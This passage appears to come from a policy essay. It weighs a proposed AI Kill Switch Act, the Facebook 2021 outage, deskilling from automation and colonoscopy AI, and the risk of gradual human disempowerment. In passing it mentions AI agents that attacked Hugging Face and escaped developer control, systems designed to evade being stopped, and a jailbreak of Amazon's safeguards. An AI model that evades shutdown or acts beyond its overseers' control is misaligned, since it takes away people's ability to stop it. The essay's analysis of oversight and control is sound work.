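These results depend on many disputable judgments. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded every incident, and Perez settled disagreements himself or by rules fixed in advance. Their codes matched in 80% of incidents for what had stopped the system, but in only 60% for whether a stop was feasible. When Perez checked 24 difficult cases where the codes matched, he changed the coding of five. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear.

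The main result depends especially on the rule for classifying deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms. Perez classed them as a gap in the law because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove them. Someone else might say that platforms lack the technology to screen such content reliably. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all 331 were technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. That assumption is extreme, and in Perez's own narrower test the share fell only to 68%.

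The finding about agents does not depend much on that rule, but it comes from just 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

If the pattern holds for such agents, the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a working means of stopping them would be more valuable than its emergency order, which can't produce a missing switch. But engineers may not be able to comply. Axios reported in September that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

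### Should a government have this power?

A government's power to shut down AI is most useful when a company has reasons to keep a dangerous system running. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test on 27 June, and Hugging Face, which was harmed as a result, had no say. Companies also lose revenue when they stop a popular product, while other people may bear much of the harm if it keeps running. The groups endorsing the bill include the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaign against extreme risks from AI.

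The bill would also give companies a clearer procedure than the one Anthropic faced in June. The Secretary would need to identify a covered incident, report to Congress and defend the decision in court if the company sued. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have counted as a covered incident, because a person getting round a model's safeguards is different from a model escaping its developer's control. But the bill would not change export controls, so an administration that could not meet the bill's conditions might have the Commerce Department send another letter instead.

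Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly against a cyberattack. He thought officials were far more likely to use it wrongly or cause unforeseen problems. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents, which supports his point about speed, since the department would usually know less than the company. An order might still help if an incident lasts for weeks, or if a company knows about the danger and refuses to act.

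Misuse is a serious possibility. In August a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could look for an unintended goal in its products and would probably find one. The order would take effect at once, the same Secretary would decide the first appeal, and the company would lose customers while it waited for a court to rule.

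Companies would also have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. It is not clear that they would have to suspend the account on request, but a company that depends on the department's goodwill might find it hard to refuse, even if the account belonged to a journalist or a political opponent.

An honest official can also order a shutdown that turns out to be a mistake, and the mistake costs more the longer the shutdown lasts. Suppose that shutting down a model costs its customers $50 million a day and that leaving it on might cause $2 billion of damage. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 2.5%. A seven-day shutdown, which is how long a company might wait for an answer to its first appeal, costs $350 million, so the chance has to be above 17.5%. Evidence too weak to justify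 a long precautionary shutdown can therefore be enough to justify a brief one.

The bill does little to make officials weigh the disruption that stopping a model could cause. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but that requirement doesn't mention what the stop itself might disrupt. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the proposal worries businesses that need their software to keep working. A careful Secretary could start by slowing the model or restricting a single capability, but only if the company had built those options.

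Thierer also expects companies to do the minimum that the government requires and then stop competing on safety. This may happen with a rule that lists four abilities but no tests for them. That is as much a reason to write a better rule as to have no rule, since the companies' published frameworks do not currently commit them even to that minimum.

Perez would add limits that address several of these objections. An order would state the activity to be stopped, the reasons and the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. He would also let officials send orders to cloud companies and other infrastructure suppliers. This would help if a developer refused to act, but it would extend the risk of misuse to more businesses. The expiry date would matter most to a company stopped by mistake, because the government would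 have to show that the danger remained. Under the current bill, the company has to persuade the Secretary or a court that the danger has passed.

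## Whether people could still stop or replace machines they depend on

A law can require a company to keep a working kill switch, but it can't ensure that anyone will be able to use it ten years later. The people in charge may be unable to reach the controls. They may no longer know how to use them, or how to do the machine's work by hand once it has stopped. Or they may have both the access and the knowledge but find the consequences of stopping the machine too severe to accept. Each of these problems needs its own remedy, since training staff, for example, won't give them access to the controls.

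### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

In 2021 Facebook's engineers lost access to their own data centres. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, according to Communications of the ACM. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by one of the company's incident managers, says it lasted about six hours. The engineers were trying to restart a system, but they would have needed much the same access to stop one.

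Facebook (2021) published an engineering account the next day. A private network, the backbone, links its data centres. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command that was supposed to measure the backbone's capacity and instead took down all its connections. Facebook had a tool for blocking dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through.

A protective feature then made the outage worse. Facebook runs its own domain name servers, which other computers use to find its services. Each site with these servers stops advertising itself to the internet if it loses contact with the data centres, because that usually means it has a bad connection. This is sensible when one site has a problem and others can answer in its place. On 4 October every site lost contact and withdrew, so nobody outside could find the servers, although they were still running.

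The engineers couldn't log in to the data centres because the network was down. Facebook's "out-of-band" route, which is meant for managing equipment when the main network fails, was down too. The loss of the domain name servers also broke many of the internal tools that staff normally use to investigate an outage.

Facebook therefore sent people to the data centres. It had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access, so engineers needed extra time to get in and start work. Some employees' digital badges also stopped opening doors, NZ Herald reported, and engineers who had come to assess the outage could not get into secure areas containing servers, according to Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*. The company's own account does not mention these badge problems. Staff used Zoom, LinkedIn and Discord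 because the company's messaging platform was down.

If a harmful program had been running in those data centres that day, the engineers would have had the same trouble reaching it. The outage would have cut the program off from the internet, but not from the other machines in its building.

Facebook judged that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery. That is reasonable for a company that intruders attack constantly and that rarely loses its whole network. The failure of the backup route is harder to defend, because a backup that fails along with the main system gives no protection when it is needed. A company can test for this by turning off the main network, at least in one building, and checking whether staff can still open the doors, phone each other and log in.

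### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation weakens the skills people need to take over from it. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, dealt mainly with process plants and aircraft. She observed that designers often automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking control when the automation fails.

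Operators who seldom control the process by hand get worse at it. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did when they ran the plant themselves. Watching the machine is poor practice for running it, and people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

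Familiarity with a system helps, but it isn't enough. Knight Capital's engineers knew their own router and what it was supposed to do, yet they spread the fault by removing the code that worked.

### Polish endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at what happened to doctors' work on days when the software was off.

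Four Polish clinics introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial and used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, while the doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

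Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though its true size is very uncertain. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance on AI, according to Rogelberg (2025).

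There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all, or any, of the decline. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in total in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might find less. He also questioned whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, rather than change a habit.

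The study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considered this an important gap because the time spent looking can strongly affect how much doctors find. Zhou also thought that the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustment. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

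Another figure in the study complicates the skill explanation. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% that doctors had found without it in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose performance had already declined from using it. But heavier workloads or different patients could also explain the pattern, if they lowered the detection rate both with and without the software.

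### A newer trial in Norway

A larger study published in June 2026 found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway uses this measure because it doesn't require laboratory results.

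| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work was measured, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Both results would fit a dip in unaided performance that lasts only while doctors still have the software. That would be good news for anyone who has to take over permanently, but less so for a doctor whose software fails unexpectedly.

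The Norwegian result has weak points too. The experienced doctors did not measurably improve with the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The statistics for this group are also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

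*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So there is little evidence that a few months of AI assistance damages an expert's skill. The studies also tested a fairly mild form of automation. All these doctors still steered the camera, examined the bowel and decided what to remove. Bainbridge was more worried about operators who hardly touch the controls for years, and about successors who never learned to use them.

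### When nobody trains the next operators

An organisation can lose a skill even if no individual forgets anything, because people leave. Suppose that 40 people at a company know how to do a job by hand when a machine takes it over. If 15% of those who remain leave each year and nobody trains replacements, the number after *t* years is 40 × 0.85<sup>*t*</sup>. After ten years that is 7.9, or about eight people. Training three new people a year would make a large difference:

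| Years after automation | No training | Three people trained each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 29 | 34 |
| 5 | 18 | 29 |
| 8 | 11 | 25 |
| 10 | 8 | 24 |

If the company needs 12 people to cover every shift by hand, it loses that ability during the eighth year. Nobody would notice at the time, because the machine would still be doing the work. The eight people left after ten years may also be badly out of practice, and only they could teach anyone else. With three trainees a year, the number levels off at 20, because the 15% lost each year is then also three people.

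### When a working switch goes unused

The shortage of trained people also makes stopping the machine more expensive. Suppose the machine does work worth £1 million a day, and the original 40 people could do 80% of it by hand. Stopping the machine would cost £200,000 a day. Ten years later, the remaining eight people can do only 16% of the work, so stopping it would cost £840,000 a day.

Suppose engineers suspect a fault and need to switch the machine off for ten days to investigate. They think there is a 5% chance that the fault will cause £100 million of damage if the machine keeps running, an expected loss of £5 million. At the start, a stop costs £2 million and is clearly worthwhile. Ten years later, the fault is just as dangerous and the switch still works, but a stop costs £8.4 million. On these figures, the managers would be right to leave a possibly dangerous machine running.

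The managers could still afford a five-day stop, at £4.2 million, so a quicker way of investigating the fault would help. But the best time to deal with the problem was years earlier, when the company let its trained staff go. That decision saved money every month, and the harm wasn't apparent until someone wanted to stop the machine. The Pentagon had the authority to stop using Claude and a deadline for doing so, but it still used the model after the deadline.

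Businesses that use hosted AI models could face similar costs. If a model becomes unavailable, the work built around it "could be disrupted overnight", Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Darren Guccione, who runs another security company, Keeper Security, expected smaller firms to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both men have a commercial interest in companies' worries about security, but their point about shared models still matters, because a stop can do much more harm to a whole economy than to any one customer. A single firm that loses its model can move to another supplier, but if a thousand firms lose the same model at once, that supplier may not have enough chips for all of them.

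### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, a state could raise its money from companies that employ hardly anyone, and it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Culture could also come to serve people less if machines produced most of it. The paper, as quoted by Chin and colleagues, describes how people might end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

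People could become unable, in practice, to stop or replace machines they depend on even if no machine rebels. An organisation hands another task to machines because a rival that did so has become cheaper or faster. If it refused, it would lose business and the rival would carry on. Every off switch might still work, but a company that used one would ruin itself without stopping its rivals. Everyone would have to stop together, and the government organising this might depend on the same systems for its revenue and advice. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's influence.

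In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough, along with systems spread over many machines and problems that nobody detects. They agree that people could lose their influence gradually, without any single disaster, but they present this as possible under certain conditions, not as a forecast. In their view, handing work to machines does not amount to disempowerment if people keep the right to decide, have an alternative to switch to, and have institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would fail and why nobody could restore them.

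Another objection is that people have depended on electricity for a century without losing the ability to regulate power companies. Defenders of the argument can answer that power companies still need human workers and that AI might remove that need, but this assumes that AI will become good enough to do nearly everything. A further objection is that people with capable and loyal AI advisers would see their influence slipping and use the advisers to defend it. They might, but a company with good advice would still face competition, so the advisers would have to help people reach and enforce agreements that their rivals also kept.

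Some philosophers question whether control is the right thing to worry about. Chin and colleagues cite one who argues that people never had control and so can't lose it, and another who argues that control over others isn't always good. They define control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people could stay in control of what matters to them without directing every machine, and could lose control of something minor without losing control of anything important. Nobody needs to preserve a skill just because a machine has replaced it. For example, few people can still use a slide rule, but that doesn't matter because a broken calculator is easy to replace.

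The idea that a whole society could forget how to stop or replace its machines is conjecture. The evidence of lost access comes from one company on one day, and the studies of skill cover 32 doctors, with conflicting results. A society also has more to fall back on than a company does, including manuals, retired staff, foreign experts and rival machines. It would probably relearn most things eventually, but relearning a task might take longer than the society can go without the result. For example, a city has days to restore its water supply, but training an operator may take months.

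### Drills and grid restarts

Facebook's outage offers some evidence that practice helps people keep a skill. Once the backbone was back, the company could not turn everything on at once. The data centres' power use had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had long run "storm" exercises, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It credited these with giving its staff the experience to bring the load back in stages without another major failure. This is the company's own judgement, and nobody knows how the restart would have gone without the exercises. They had also never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, which was the part that gave engineers the most trouble.

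A power grid has a similar problem on a larger scale. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. If a whole grid goes down, engineers have to carry out a black start, beginning with the few stations that can start unaided, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel generators. One such station energises a stretch of line and supplies the next station with enough power to start. The engineers then reconnect customers in blocks. If they add too many at once, demand exceeds supply, the station shuts down to protect itself, and they have to begin again. They usually restart several separate areas this way and match their alternating currents precisely before joining them.

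Spain and Portugal restarted their grids after a blackout on 28 April 2025, and almost all customers had power again by the next morning. Both countries used hydroelectric stations, but Spain also drew power from France and Morocco, so the restart did not rely only on their own stations. Grid companies can't black out a country to rehearse the full procedure, so they test individual stations and train staff on simulators. They also pay some stations to keep restart equipment that may sit idle for decades.

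In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do so because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Restoring power on a newer grid with fewer local staff might have taken longer.

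Everyone involved in a restart has to be able to communicate, and ordinary phones are a poor choice because mobile masts have limited batteries. Grid controllers and other emergency staff need radios or satellite phones with their own power supply. Facebook could have kept a paper list of phone numbers and agreed on an outside chat service for very little money.

### AI-free fallbacks and what they cost

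Perez argues that the law should provide for stopping a system and for the possibility that the stop fails, with spare capacity and fallbacks that don't depend on AI. A second AI supplier would not count as a fallback, because one government order or attack could stop both suppliers.

An AI-free fallback can do less than the machine did. If an AI agent runs a company's payroll, the fallback might be for staff with a spreadsheet to send the bank last month's payments again and correct the differences later. The company may decide that some other work can wait a week. Guccione advises starting with an inventory of which processes use which models, because a company can't plan for the loss of a model it has forgotten it uses.

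Many organisations seem to lack a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. ITPro reported that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals in a Kiteworks survey had none. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but even half that share would be a lot.

The company with 40 trained people might run a modest programme that keeps 20 of them in practice with two days of manual work each a year, or 40 working days in total. Training three new people a year for four weeks each would add 60 days, bringing the total to 100, a little under half of one full-time job. The company would also lose some output during the drills and have to maintain the manual equipment. After ten years, 24 people could do 48% of the work, so a stop would cost roughly £520,000 a day instead of £840,000. The ten-day stop would then cost £5.2 million, just above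 the £5 million expected loss from leaving the machine on. It would be worthwhile if the company trained slightly more people or shortened the investigation by a day.

Practice may also have to involve more than switching the AI off now and then. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days throughout the study, which is close to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift. If Budzyń and colleagues are right about the cause, those days did not prevent the decline. Zhou's clinic at Stanford reports each doctor's detection rate and works with those whose rates are low. An organisation that did the same for work without AI would at least notice a skill declining while it still had people who could teach it.
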